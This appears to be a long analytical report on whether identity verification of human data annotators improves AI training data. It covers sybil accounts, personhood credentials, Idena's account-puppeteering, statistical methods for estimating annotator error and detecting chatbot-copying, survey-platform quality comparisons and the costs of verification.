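Under the proposal, an independent body with published criteria certifies that an annotator is one unique person. The annotator keeps this credential along with a lasting identifier that no platform owns. Data companies can add their own credentials, for instance to show that the annotator is eligible to use a certain rubric. The annotator signs each judgement together with the time, and the developer can check the signature and the certificate without learning the annotator's name. An auditor can repeat the check later. If the annotator turns out to have cheated, the certifying body can revoke the credential, and the developer can find every judgement that person signed.

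A lasting identifier could expose someone who works for two data companies on the same project, which neither company can easily do alone. Once somebody had detected undisclosed chatbot use, a developer could also remove everything that the worker had signed. This would help because a few workers were behind most of the ChatGPT-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found. Ontology is right that sybil accounts can be worse than random noise.

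Ontology does not measure how many labels come from sybil accounts. It calls the share "non-trivial" based on anecdotal evidence and acknowledges that rigorous figures are scarce. It also offers ONT ID for issuing credentials and ONTO Wallet for storing them, so it has an interest in concluding that the standards are mature and developers need only adopt them. It says it sells neither a complete evaluation platform nor a compliance service.

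### What selective disclosure leaves out

Selective disclosure lets an annotator show an issuer's statement without revealing who they are, but it doesn't prove that the issuer checked for duplicates. If the issuer never did, one person could enrol five times and receive five credentials certifying a unique person, and all five would pass every cryptographic test. This is the weak point in Ontology's argument that annotators can prove they are unique in the same way they prove they are eligible for a rubric.

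Revocation doesn't make up for failing to detect duplicate accounts at enrolment. The certifying body has to find duplicates before it can revoke them, and if it can do that reliably, it should refuse them at enrolment. Ontology expects that operators will be unable to create accounts faster than the body can revoke them, but by the time the body revokes a credential, the labels may already have shaped a reward model.

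Even with an honest and competent issuer, the developer has to recognise when the same credential has come back under a second account. Privacy protections make this harder. If an annotator presents the same credential to two data companies, the companies can compare records and see that it is the same person. Fett and colleagues' remedy is batch issuance, in which the issuer gives the annotator many credentials with the same facts but different salts and keys. The annotator uses a new one for each verifier, or even for each session, so the verifiers can't link the credentials.

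An annotator with a batch of twenty copies of a credential could then open twenty accounts on one project. Each copy would truthfully certify that its holder is a unique person, but the developer couldn't tell that all twenty accounts belonged to the same person. The issuer could prevent this by putting a fixed project identifier in every copy, but then the issuer would know which identifier belonged to which annotator.

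Fett and colleagues state that their format lacks the security properties of an anonymous credential. An issuer and a verifier that cooperate can recognise a credential they have both seen, even if the holder disclosed none of the hidden facts. Batch issuance doesn't change that, because the issuer signed every copy. Ontology names this specification as the implementation of its proposal, but keeping the promise of uniqueness without identity requires more than the specification provides.

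Personhood credentials, as Adler and colleagues define them, add what is missing. A common way to build the pseudonym starts with a secret number $s$ inside the credential and the name $c$ of the project. The annotator's device computes

$$n = F(s, c)$$

where $F$ is a function that nobody can practically reverse. The device also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the developer that $n$ comes from a valid credential but reveals neither the credential nor $s$. The same person always gets the same $n$ on the same project, so a second account is immediately visible. On another project $c$ is different, and the two values of $n$ can't be linked.

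The value of $c$ has to be the developer's project. If it is the data company's name, an annotator who joins the same project through two companies gets two pseudonyms, and the developer again counts two people. Project-specific pseudonyms also make it harder to build the portable record of consistent judgement that Ontology wants, because other projects can't link an annotator's work unless the annotator proves the connection, which someone with a bad record would presumably choose not to do.

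*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) presents a more complete construction. It combines personhood credentials with credentials that people issue to each other to record reputation and real-world interactions, and uses zero-knowledge proofs so that a person's activities in different contexts can't be linked. The paper also formally defines resistance to sybil accounts. The cryptography can protect a finding that somebody is new, but trusted authorities still have to make that finding and issue the credentials that attest to uniqueness, as Douceur's result would suggest.

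With a careful issuer and a fixed project pseudonym, the proposal could achieve most of what Ontology hopes for on uniqueness. It would not establish who controls the account after the check.

### Verified people who gave up their accounts

Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019, was designed to give every person one account, one vote and an equal reward. Ohlhaver and colleagues followed it until a crisis in May 2022. Mikhail Nikulin, one of the three authors, founded Idena, and he and co-author Paula Berman hold its tokens. Puja Ohlhaver holds no tokens and was not paid for the study.

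Idena required every participant to attend an online ceremony at the same moment, once every one to three weeks, and solve six puzzles in two minutes. It never asked for a name or a face. Each puzzle showed a series of pictures in two orders, only one of which told a coherent story. Other participants had made the puzzles, and during the period studied bots didn't manage to create accounts by solving them. Because everyone took the test at once, one person could rarely manage two accounts and very rarely three, according to an estimate based on anecdotes. An account needed four successful ceremonies to reach full "human" status.

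The designers had also considered account sales. A secret code called a private key controlled each account, and 20% of the account's earnings stayed locked in it as a stake. Buying an account was risky because a seller who kept a copy of the key could later withdraw the stake, which would cancel the account's verified status. The buyer would also have to pass the next ceremony.

This seems to have discouraged sales, but operators instead paid people to attend the ceremonies and kept the keys themselves. Some used modified versions of Idena's software that hid the key from the participant. In December 2020, an operator in Russia told the Idena team that he was paying over 500 people in local currency to take part or find others to take part. Ohlhaver and colleagues call this practice "puppeteering".

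Small rewards made it worthwhile. In the later period an account earned between about $2 and $14 per round for 15 to 30 minutes of work, though nobody knows how much of that the operators passed on. The study puts the median wage in Indonesia at $0.72 an hour, so an operator who paid that rate for half an hour would have spent $0.36 to collect at least $2.

Idena first put warnings in the puzzles, but they had little effect. In March 2021, it began letting participants formally assign their accounts to a shared pool, so that pools would at least be visible and operators would no longer need participants' keys. Pools became cheaper to run and grew quickly. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the share of accounts outside any pool fell from 62% to 27%, while the share in pools of more than 15 accounts rose from 22% to 61%.

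The researchers then examined all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. In every one, they found signs that a third party still held the participants' keys, such as accounts making the same transaction simultaneously or in sequence, and rewards flowing to the operator. Payments between pools suggested that some had the same owner, so the researchers counted 23 separate entities. In May 2022, these 23 made up less than 0.6% of the network's distinct entities but controlled at least about 40% of its accounts and the distribution of about 48% of its rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of the network's roughly 15,000 accounts, an average of more than 900 each.

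The evidence that a few operators controlled these accounts is fairly strong, because the transactions are public. It is less clear how many participants didn't understand that they were being used. The same transactions could come from people who knowingly hired someone to manage a tedious technical task. Ohlhaver and colleagues argue against this because they found no advertisements for such a service and no complaints from dissatisfied customers. Two operators who together had about 14% of the accounts admitted paying people to attend the ceremonies, and one pool operator in Egypt shared images of children taking part. But the researchers didn't survey the participants, and they inspected the pools by hand. The 40% figure could also be too low, because they left out 84 pools of 15 to 100 accounts.

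Nikulin's role gave the study access to private messages from operators, and a founder has little reason to exaggerate how badly his own system failed. However, Idena changed its design after the crisis, so the study's argument that the problem affects every system of this kind is convenient for the project. Other researchers can check the transactions, but not what happened between operators and participants.

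### Would the same thing happen in annotation?

Idena paid each account for proving that a human being was behind it and for keeping a computer running, so a person could earn more by adding accounts, with hardly any extra work. An annotation platform pays for completed tasks, so someone with thirty accounts earns more only by completing more tasks. Data companies can also interview applicants, learn their names, measure the quality of their work and withhold payment, which Idena could not do. For these reasons, the 40% is no guide to how many annotation accounts have a hidden operator.

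People still have reasons to hold several accounts. Annotators often have to wait for tasks, and a person with more accounts would presumably be offered more tasks. An operator with a chatbot can also complete tasks at very little cost, which brings the economics closer to Idena's. Requiring real names doesn't necessarily prevent this either. The North Korean team with 30 false identities had bought accounts on Upwork, a platform that people join under their own names.

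Renting an account is harder to detect than selling one. Re-verification should catch a buyer, whose face won't match the one on file, but a renter can bring the original person back for each check. Idena's participants had to verify themselves every few weeks, which is probably more often than most annotators do, and operators paid them to turn up.

A platform could make renting accounts more expensive by checking faces at random moments during work, since the verified person would then have to stay near the computer. A developer could also count a group of accounts under one operator as a single opinion, but only if it had discovered the group. Idena did something similar by giving each pool one vote, so pools with more than 15 accounts had about 2.4% of the votes despite having 61% of all accounts. Even when a random check confirms that the right person is at the keyboard, the answer they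 submit may have come from a chatbot on their phone.

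## Does knowing who the annotators are improve the data?

With a perfect identity check, a developer could confirm that fifty accounts belong to fifty people, but the check wouldn't make any of them better at judging. It could still improve the data, because the developer could count each person's opinion once and follow each person's work over time. Alternatively, the developer could test the labels themselves and ignore who produced them.

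### Counting independent judgements

Because shared mistakes don't cancel out, correlated judgements are worth less than their number suggests. Write $\rho$ for the average correlation between two annotators' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Then $n$ annotators carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. This number is their effective sample size. Fifty annotators with $\rho = 0.1$ count as 50/5.9, or about 8.5. Hiring more people hardly helps, since 500 annotators with the same correlation count as 9.8, and no number of them would ever count as more than 10.

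Sybil accounts are an extreme case. Suppose each annotator is right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and the developer takes the majority verdict of 55 accounts:

| Who holds the 55 accounts | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 55 people | 99.9% |
| 45 people, one of whom holds 11 accounts | 96% |
| 5 people with 11 accounts each | 84% |

The formula correctly gives an effective sample size of five for the last row. Each account there is a perfect copy of 10 of the other 54, so $\rho$ averages 10/54.

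In the middle row, when one person holds 11 of the 55 accounts, the majority is wrong about once in 24 questions, compared with roughly once in 1,000 when the accounts belong to 55 separate people. If the developer knew that the 11 accounts had one owner and counted them as one vote, the majority of the 45 people would be right 99.8% of the time, even if the developer didn't replace the duplicates.

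These figures optimistically assume that different people's errors are unrelated. If the correlation $\rho$ between their errors is 0.1, the five people with 11 accounts each would together count as 3.6 independent annotators, and 55 verified people would count as 8.6. Verification would more than double the information, but the developer would still have far less than 55 independent annotators would provide.

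An identity check removes only the correlation that comes from duplicate accounts. Verified people can still take the same shortcuts or consult the same chatbot, and asking the chatbot separately each time doesn't make its answers independent. Zhang and colleagues had five models label the same questions three times each. Two sets of answers from the same model usually remained correlated even after the researchers used the third set to account for the answers the model tends to give.

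### What a lasting record makes possible

A persistent pseudonym links all of one annotator's labels without revealing their name. With that link, a developer can estimate how often each annotator is wrong, even without knowing any of the correct answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced a way to do this for errors in patient records, and the method is now commonly used to combine annotators' labels.

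A simplified example shows why it is possible. Annotators A, B and C each decide whether several thousand chatbot answers are harmful. Half of the answers are harmful, and each annotator errs equally often in both directions. The developer can't see who is right, but it can count how often they agree: A and B on 58% of answers, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 52%. If their errors are independent, the accuracies $p_A$ and $p_B$ determine how often A and B agree:

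$$2 \times \text{agreement}_{AB} - 1 = (2p_A - 1)(2p_B - 1)$$

The left side is 0.16 for A and B, 0.16 for A and C, and 0.04 for B and C. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives $(2p_A - 1)^2 = 0.64$, so A is right 90% of the time. B and C are each right 60% of the time.

The developer can now do better than a majority vote. Suppose A calls an answer harmful, while B and C call it harmless. If the answer is harmful, the probability of these three verdicts is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is harmless, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The answer therefore has an 80% probability of being harmful, although two of the three annotators called it harmless.

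Dawid and Skene's method also handles more than two categories and estimates a separate rate for each kind of mistake, so it can distinguish an annotator who often misses harmful answers from one who often flags harmless ones. It starts with a rough guess at the correct labels, estimates each annotator's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing much.

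The calculation gives wrong results if two of the annotators are the same person. Suppose C is a second account that belongs to B and submits the same labels. B and C now agree 100% of the time, while A still agrees with each of them 58% of the time. The formula then gives B and C an accuracy of 100% and A an accuracy of 58%. The developer would completely trust B, who is right 60% of the time, and might dismiss A, the only good annotator on the project. Two people who copy from the same chatbot can produce a similar result. This kind of quality control therefore depends on the annotators being separate people who judge separately.

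The calculation also has to assume that annotators are mostly right. A, B and C would agree just as often if their accuracies were 10%, 40% and 40%. On questions where most verdicts are wrong, as in one of Wen's tests, the calculation would favour the wrong answers, and verifying the annotators' identities would not correct this.

A lasting record can also show that an annotator's standards are shifting. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, reports an experiment on hate speech in which annotators became slightly less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as they worked through the task. A developer can notice this only if it knows which labels came from the same person, and in what order. A sudden change might mean that somebody else has taken over the account or that the annotator has started using a chatbot, although the material may also have become harder. Within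 one project, an ordinary worker number is enough to track these changes. A portable pseudonym is useful when the annotator moves to another project or another data company.

### Why replaceable identities weaken reputation

A record does little to encourage good work if an annotator can abandon it. Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, using a game in which players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, they get one point each, and if both cheat, they get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat gets two points and the cooperator loses one. Players can look up the history of their partner's name. In each period some players leave, and the same number of newcomers arrive.

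If names are permanent, everyone can cooperate all the time, because players punish anybody who cheated in the previous period and otherwise cooperate. If names are free to replace, a cheat can return as a newcomer with a clean history. The players could agree that a single act of cheating ends cooperation for everyone, but then one person pressing the wrong key would ruin the game. A sturdier convention is for newcomers to "pay their dues": established players sometimes cheat them, and they put up with it until they have a good record of their own. If a share $\alpha$ of the players leaves each period, the average score is approximately

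$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2 - \alpha}$$

compared with 1 under permanent names. When a tenth of the players leave each period, the score is about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does much better than this in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. Honest newcomers therefore pay for the possibility that they are old cheats with new names.

Annotators are in a somewhat similar position. If dismissed annotators can open another account the next day, a data company has reason to distrust all its new recruits, and might give them fewer tasks or make them pass long tests. If dismissed annotators couldn't come back, the company could trust new recruits sooner. But the comparison is limited because a data company and an annotator aren't equals. The company decides what counts as cheating, and an annotator with a permanent pseudonym can't escape a mistaken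 judgement by starting again.

This argument does not require legal names. Friedman and Resnick proposed giving each person one pseudonym per "arena", such as a group of online forums, that they could not replace. People would have the same incentive to behave well as under their real names, because they could not start again. A larger arena makes a bad record harder to escape, but it also links more of a person's activity.

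They recognised that someone could collect several pseudonyms by borrowing other people's identities, but expected most people to be very reluctant to lend theirs once strong digital identities existed. Experience since then has been less encouraging, including puppeteering on Idena and the reported resale of World ID verifications. This matters because a permanent pseudonym supports a reputation only if the same person keeps using it.

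### Judging the work and ignoring the worker

Many developers would rather measure quality directly than verify identity. One way is to hide gold questions, which are tasks with known answers, among the real tasks. An annotator who gets enough of them right has shown some competence, whatever name is on the account.

In *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, the engineer Heeba Khan describes such a system for recordings of calls to a health hotline in Mozambique. Three annotators transcribed the calls, translated them into English and extracted facts such as the diseases mentioned. Trusted people, including doctors, had already annotated three of the 30 recordings in each batch, but the annotators didn't know which three. The system compared the annotators' work on those three with a frozen copy of the trusted answers, using a different measure for each task. For transcription, it counted how many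 characters would have to change to match the trusted version. Khan calls the pass marks, 85% for transcription and 90% for the other two tasks, educated guesses.

Khan's team decided against checking whether annotators agreed with one another, because three people who mishear a word the same way will agree. Khan thinks that statistics could solve this problem with 30 annotators, but whether it could depends on why they make mistakes. If the correlation between their errors, $\rho$, is 0.1, the 30 count as about 7.7 independent annotators, and if a muffled word sounds like "malaria" to nearly everyone, the larger group will mishear it too. Gold questions, which have trusted answers, avoid this problem as long as those answers are right.

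This system has to link each annotator's work across batches, because three gold questions provide very little evidence on their own. It doesn't require a passport to do this. Suppose an annotator makes a serious mistake on one question in five. The chance of answering three gold questions without one is 0.8³, or 51%. After ten batches and 30 gold questions, it is about 0.1%. Annotators could do at most two batches a day, so ten batches take at least five days. Someone who can open a new account after each bad batch never builds up the record that would expose them.

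Even 20 gold questions give only a rough idea of an annotator's accuracy. Someone who gets 14 of them right could plausibly have a true accuracy between 48% and 85%. With 350 right out of 500, the range narrows to between 66% and 74%. Another advantage of a pseudonym that carries over between projects is that it lets these results accumulate, provided the work is similar enough for earlier scores to help predict later accuracy.

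Duplicate accounts can also help a person identify the gold questions. In Khan's design, 27 of the 30 recordings in a batch go to only one annotator. If a developer reuses the same gold recordings across accounts, a person with two accounts could compare their batches and guess that any recording in both is a test.

Gold questions don't detect an annotator who secretly uses a chatbot that answers them correctly. They also require a correct answer, and many preference comparisons don't have one that everybody would accept. Establishing the correct answer to an expert task may cost hundreds of dollars.

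### Peer prediction when annotators use chatbots

Peer prediction is meant to score annotators without known answers. Simple agreement is a poor score because it rewards people who always choose the most common label. If only 5% of messages are toxic, an annotator who marks everything "not toxic" will agree with most colleagues most of the time. Correlated agreement, the method Zhang and colleagues started from, removes this advantage. It gives a bonus when two annotators give the same answer to a question and a penalty when their answers to two different questions match. Someone who always gives the same answer gets as much in penalties as in bonuses and scores zero.

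But if two annotators copy the same chatbot, their answers vary from question to question and still match, so they score well. Zhang and colleagues have the developer ask a chatbot to label the questions too. They then compare annotators only within groups of questions that the developer's chatbot labelled the same way. For a choice between two answers, the score in each group is:

$$P(\text{agree on the same question}) - P(\text{agree on different questions})$$

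Suppose that, among the pairs in which the chatbot preferred answer A, careful annotators all prefer A in the same 80% and B in the rest. Two of them agree 100% of the time when they judge the same pair and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time when they judge different pairs, so they score 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. An annotator who copied the chatbot always says A, which matches a careful colleague 80% of the time whether they judge the same pair or different ones, so the score is zero. The score therefore measures the agreement that the chatbot's answers can't explain.

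How well this works depends on how people cheat. The method has a guarantee against annotators who judge some questions honestly and copy or guess the rest. The guarantee requires that, within each group, two people's answers are more closely related than a person's and a chatbot's, or two chatbots'. In the researchers' tests, this generally held if the developer's chatbot was the same model that the cheating annotators had used. To guard against annotators who form an opinion and then blend it with the chatbot's answer, the developer's labels would have to account for nearly all of the correlation between chatbot answers. They didn't, even when all the answers came from one model.

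Real datasets don't record which annotators cheated, so Zhang and colleagues simulated cheating. They took existing human labels, treated them as honest, and replaced some of the annotators with copies of a chatbot, random guessers, or people who nearly always chose the most common label. One dataset had 3,459 social media comments labelled by Mechanical Turk workers, and another had 10,461 preference comparisons by Prolific workers. The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen honest annotator would score higher than a randomly chosen cheat. A result of 0.5 is no better than chance.

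| What the annotators judged | Dawid and Skene's method | Correlated agreement | Correlated agreement using chatbot labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The chatbot labels made little difference for the comments but a large one for preference comparisons, where the older methods could also fail badly. In the worst tenth of the simulated crowds, Dawid and Skene's method scored 0.41 or less, meaning it ranked the cheat above the honest annotator more often than the reverse. The new method scored 0.77 at the same point. Chatbot labels for half of the questions were usually enough for the new method to beat ordinary correlated agreement.

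In these results, the cheats used GPT-4, which also supplied the developer's labels. A developer won't usually know which model its annotators prefer, so Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score with several models and using the lowest. Some of the supposedly honest people scored below the average cheat, perhaps because they had drawn harder questions or had been cheating themselves. A low score is therefore a good reason to look more closely at an annotator, but weak grounds for dismissing one. The score could also become less useful as models improve, because if chatbots are clearly better than people at a task, any remaining agreement between people may consist of shared mistakes.

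Peer prediction also requires a developer to know whether its annotators are separate people. Suppose one person tosses a coin for each question and submits the same result from two accounts. The accounts always agree on the same question and agree half of the time on different questions. When the method pairs them with each other, they score 0.5, higher than the two careful annotators above. In a large crowd it would rarely pair them, but the risk grows with the number of accounts one person holds.

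The view that the work matters more than the worker is therefore right about names, because a developer can measure quality without knowing who the annotators are, and those measurements are more informative than a passport. But Dawid and Skene's method and peer prediction both assume that the judges are separate people, and gold questions require a record that stays with one person.

### Do vetted platforms produce better answers?

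The evidence on whether verified annotators produce better labels is indirect. It comes from comparisons between survey platforms, which vet people to different degrees.

The early comparisons came partly from the platforms. Peer and colleagues, who included Prolific's chief executive, reported that Prolific had the best data. CloudResearch, a competitor, objected that the researchers had switched off many of its quality filters. Peer's group later published the findings with a second study that used the filters.

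Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, had no ties to any platform. They gave the same survey to about 500 people on each of several platforms and counted how many gave meaningful answers, judging by attention checks, speed and whether the internet address was unique, among other signs. They then divided what they had paid by the number of high-quality respondents:

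| Platform | Cost per high-quality respondent |
|---|---|
| Prolific | $1.90 |
| CloudResearch | $2.00 |
| Mechanical Turk | $4.36 |
| Qualtrics | $8.17 |

Participants on the first three platforms each received $0.96. With the platforms' fees added, the figures in the table imply that about 66% of respondents on Prolific were usable, compared with 26% on Mechanical Turk. Vetting evidently doesn't have to make good data more expensive, because a developer also pays for the answers it throws away.

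Equal pay rules out one explanation for the difference between those three platforms, but self-selection remains the most obvious one. People choose which platform to join, so the samples differed from the start. The average participant was 37 on Prolific and 64 on Qualtrics. Qualtrics also doesn't let researchers set or see what participants earn. Where the platform allowed it, the researchers recruited only people with at least 100 completed surveys and an approval rating of 95% or more. This requirement is a form of the dues Friedman and Resnick described, and it means the samples provide little evidence about newcomers.

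The most informative comparison is between CloudResearch and Mechanical Turk. CloudResearch's toolkit filtered Mechanical Turk's own workers, so both groups came from the same pool and were paid the same, yet a usable respondent cost less than half as much with the toolkit. That is good evidence for screening, but it doesn't show that identity checks were responsible, because the filters select people for the quality of their answers. If anything, the result supports judging the work itself.

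These results also go out of date. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* (Cohen, Lempert and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study by Peer that found no difference between Prolific and Mechanical Turk. Low-quality answers became noticeably more common on Mechanical Turk in 2018. Prolific's pool changed in 2021, after a blogger with an audience of mostly young women recommended it as a way to earn money. The paper's own data also come from 2021. Cohen, Lempert and colleagues excluded two of the 1,829 people who completed their study (about 0.1%) because they had taken it twice, through both Mechanical Turk and CloudResearch. Someone who used a second identity might not have shown up as a duplicate.

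Cohen and colleagues also cite a comparison by Stagnaro's group, which found that Prolific and CloudResearch had better data but less representative participants than a platform called Lucid. Mechanical Turk did badly on both measures. The stricter platform may therefore be the wrong choice for a developer that wants to know what the public thinks. Checking that participants are human would also leave most of the differences between types of platform in place, because Gordon and colleagues' 2026 comparison traced them mainly to the quality of human answers.

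None of these comparisons varies identity verification alone. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* comes closer to isolating one kind of screening, because it used the survey platform Pollfish through two channels and only one applied AI quality filters. But those filters check people's responses rather than their identities.

A proper experiment would recruit annotators from one pool at the same pay, require a random half to pass an identity check, and compare the two groups' accuracy on hidden gold questions. It would also have to track who refused the check, because if careless people left, the verified group would look better even though nobody had changed how they worked. A developer might be happy with that result, but any test that careless people dislike would have the same benefit. Without such an experiment, the case for verification rests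 on sound arithmetic about duplicate accounts and on guesses about how common they are.

### Whose judgement did the developer collect?

"Identity" can also mean social identity, which includes a person's language, age, politics and experience. These can change the label a person gives on a subjective task, so a developer may want to know them even if it doesn't care about anyone's name.

The evidence on which characteristics matter is mixed. In a study Beck worked on of people in the United States, those whose first language wasn't English labelled significantly fewer tweets as hateful than native speakers did. Labelling English-language tweets for hate speech is a common task, and according to Beck's review, 48% of the annotators in one such project lived in Venezuela. In another study, conservative annotators were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to flag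 racist language. Some studies found clear differences by gender, and others found none. How a developer presents the task can also matter. In Beck's experiment, the labels changed significantly depending on whether two questions appeared on one screen or two.

A majority vote can hide such differences. Suppose 100 annotators judge a post that uses a slur, and ten of them belong to the group it targets. Nine of those ten call the post hateful, as do 36 of the other 90. Since only 45 of the 100 voted "hateful", the developer records the post as "not hateful". If the developer also knew the annotators' backgrounds, it would see that 90% of the people the slur targets found the post hateful, compared with 40% of everyone else. Which figure to use in training is a question of values, but a developer that records only the majority's answer won't see that the groups disagreed.

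Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, argue that the whole field has this problem. They reviewed 346 papers on annotation from seven research conferences between 2020 and 2025, and criticise the habit of treating people as faulty sensors that all measure the same thing. A statistical method that assumes this can mistake a minority view for a high error rate. In the example above, Dawid and Skene's method would give the nine annotators less weight because they disagreed with the majority, and if it applied one error rate to all their work, their opinions would count for less on other posts too. The review also reports that workers in insecure jobs often give the answer they think the client wants, to avoid being penalised.

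This is a serious problem for reputation systems. If a data company scores people by how well they match the majority, a persistent pseudonym carries their legitimate dissent from one project to the next, where it looks like poor work. The review doesn't measure how much disagreement is legitimate, though, and some is certainly carelessness. A developer could learn something by repeating a few questions weeks later, since people with a settled but unusual opinion should mostly give the same answer again, unlike people who guessed. That check also requires knowing which labels came from the same person, so a lasting record can protect dissenters if the company uses it to measure consistency instead of conformity.

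Developers usually have to take annotators' word for their backgrounds, which can be unreliable when paid work requires a particular background. Douglas and colleagues cite a study of Mechanical Turk that asked participants whether they were colour-blind, then tested them, and concluded that more than half had misreported having the condition. A verified credential would help with some characteristics, such as age, nationality or a professional licence. A developer that wanted the views of nurses over 50 in Kenya could then check that its annotators fit that description without learning their names.

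Other characteristics, such as political opinion and first language, don't appear on identity documents, and nationality is a poor substitute for either. The same documents don't record scepticism of AI. In another of Beck's experiments, people corrected labels that they believed an AI had produced, and those who said they were more sceptical of AI corrected them more accurately.

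## What does verification do to cost and throughput?

A basic identity check costs a data company about $1.50, which an American annotator on the median wage of $15 an hour earns in six minutes. Whether the check saves money depends on how much work the annotator then does and how much better that work is. It can also slow a project down if many honest annotators fail or abandon the check.

### The cost of a usable label

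Developers pay for every label but want only the usable ones, meaning the judgements that survive quality control. Let $w$ be the pay and handling cost of one label, $v$ the cost of checking one annotator, $m$ the number of labels that annotator produces, and $u$ the share of labels that are usable. Then:

$$\text{cost per usable label} = \frac{w + v/m}{u}$$

Suppose a label costs $1, checking an annotator costs $5, and the checks raise the usable share of labels from 70% to 90%. Without checks, a usable label costs $1.43. If an annotator produces 100 labels, the check adds five cents to the cost of each, and a usable label costs $1.17. If an annotator produces only five, the check adds $1 to each, and a usable label costs $2.22. The check breaks even at 17.5 labels per annotator.

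The same formula gives the total amount an annotator has to earn on the project before the check pays for itself. If $u_0$ is the usable share without the check and $u_1$ the share with it, that amount is:

$$wm = v \times \frac{u_0}{u_1 - u_0}$$

In the example, the annotator would have to earn $17.50. If the check raised the usable share only from 90% to 91%, that amount would be $450.

The improvement in the usable share is therefore the most important input, and it has the weakest evidence. Vetted survey platforms deliver more usable answers, but nobody has isolated the effect of identity checks. The usable share would rise by 20 percentage points only if a project had many bad accounts and the check removed them. The formula also leaves out the benefit of removing duplicate accounts, whose labels can each pass quality control and count as usable even though they add no independent judgement.

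### What the checks cost

Most published prices for identity checks come from the companies that sell them. Trust Swiftly's *Identity Verification Pricing Comparison (2026 Update)* (2026) lists the October 2026 prices of about 30 vendors, including Trust Swiftly itself. The payments company Stripe gives its prices in *The easiest way to verify identities*, and iDmission, a smaller vendor, lists its own in *Pricing Plans*. GAO's *Identity Proofing Capabilities* reports the official price that Login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, charges agencies. GAO, which audits for Congress, also asked four commercial vendors for their prices, but none would give them.

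| Check | Price | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat face comparison | $0.10 | iDmission |
| Lookup of a US social security number | $0.50 | Stripe |
| Document and selfie | Mostly $0.45 to $2 | Vendors' list prices, collected by Trust Swiftly |
| Check listed as meeting NIST's level 2 | $4 | Vendor's list price, collected by Trust Swiftly |
| Meeting with a "trusted referee", who checks the applicant in person or by video | $25 | Vendor's list price, collected by Trust Swiftly |
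| Login.gov from July 2024 | $3 in the year of the check, then $1 a year | GAO |

Login.gov previously charged $5 per verified user, the same as in the example. It cut its prices again in July 2026, according to its newsletter *Lower pricing effective in July* (2026), which doesn't list the new prices. But Trust Swiftly claims that commercial prices are rising because deepfakes have increased both demand and the cost of security.

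Verification can cost much more per person on small projects because of monthly minimums. Persona, which Mercor works with, lists a plan at $250 a month that includes 500 checks. A data company that uses all 500 pays 50 cents per check, but one that checks only 50 people pays $5 each.

The cost per verified annotator also depends on whether the vendor charges for failed attempts. Stripe charges €1.25 per successful verification. Cognito's *Pricing*, an older price list, listed a fee of $0.50 when an applicant started and another $1.99 when they finished. Under that scheme, if 60% of applicants finished, each verified annotator would cost $2.82. At the same completion rate, a vendor that charged the full $5 for every attempt would raise the cost to $8.33, and the example would break even at about 29 labels instead of 17.5.

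Repeating the check has a similar effect, because $m$ then becomes the number of labels between checks. A developer that repeated the $5 check every ten labels would pay $1.67 per usable label however long the annotator stayed, which is more than it paid without checking.

Later checks usually cost much less than the first. iDmission charges $0.99 for the first check and $0.10 for each face comparison after that, so the first check plus one comparison on each of 250 working days would cost about $26. An American data worker with the median wage and hours earns $22,620 a year, according to the Communications Workers of America, so the checks would cost about 0.1% of that worker's earnings.

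Interruptions from identity checks may cost more than the fees. The trade publication Biometric Update reports that NIST's guidelines allow face comparison software to reject a genuine user once in 100 attempts. At that rate, an honest annotator who is checked once a day has a 92% chance of being rejected at least once in 250 days, and someone has to restore their access each time.

### Cheaper labels, but fewer of them

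Suppose 1,000 people apply to the example project, and each can produce one label per round. Without a check, the developer gets 700 usable labels per round. If the developer requires a check and only 600 applicants complete it, the total falls 23%, to 540. Each usable label still costs less with the check if the annotators stay long enough, but a team that has to start training within days may prefer to skip it and get more labels per round, even though they are more expensive.

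To keep up the original pace, at least 78% of applicants (70% divided by 90%) have to complete the check. When the improvement is smaller, the check can turn away far fewer people. If the check raised the usable share from 90% to 91%, losing just over 1% of annotators would cancel the gain.

A developer that can recruit more people can make up the loss. With about 1,300 applicants instead of 1,000, it would get 700 usable labels per round after the same check. Alternatively, the 600 verified annotators could each do 30% more work, using some of the time they now spend waiting for tasks. But three hours of waiting is only about a tenth of the median 29-hour working week in the American survey, so the waiting time might not be enough.

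### Who doesn't get through

The example assumes a 60% completion rate, but the evidence on real rates is mixed. Trust Swiftly says that charging for successful checks alone saves its customers only a few percent, because most people who start a check finish it or get approved. This is a vendor's observation about its own market, but it suggests that completion rates are usually well above 60%.

*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five commercial products and found more failures. The US General Services Administration recruited 3,991 people, who photographed their identity cards and faces on their own phones. The results included only genuine users, yet the best product rejected 10.5% of them, three others rejected 14% to 16%, and the worst rejected 53.1%. A face comparison that meets NIST's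 standard would account for only about one percentage point of each rejection rate. The rest presumably came from other steps, such as photographing the card, checking the document or checking that a living person is present.

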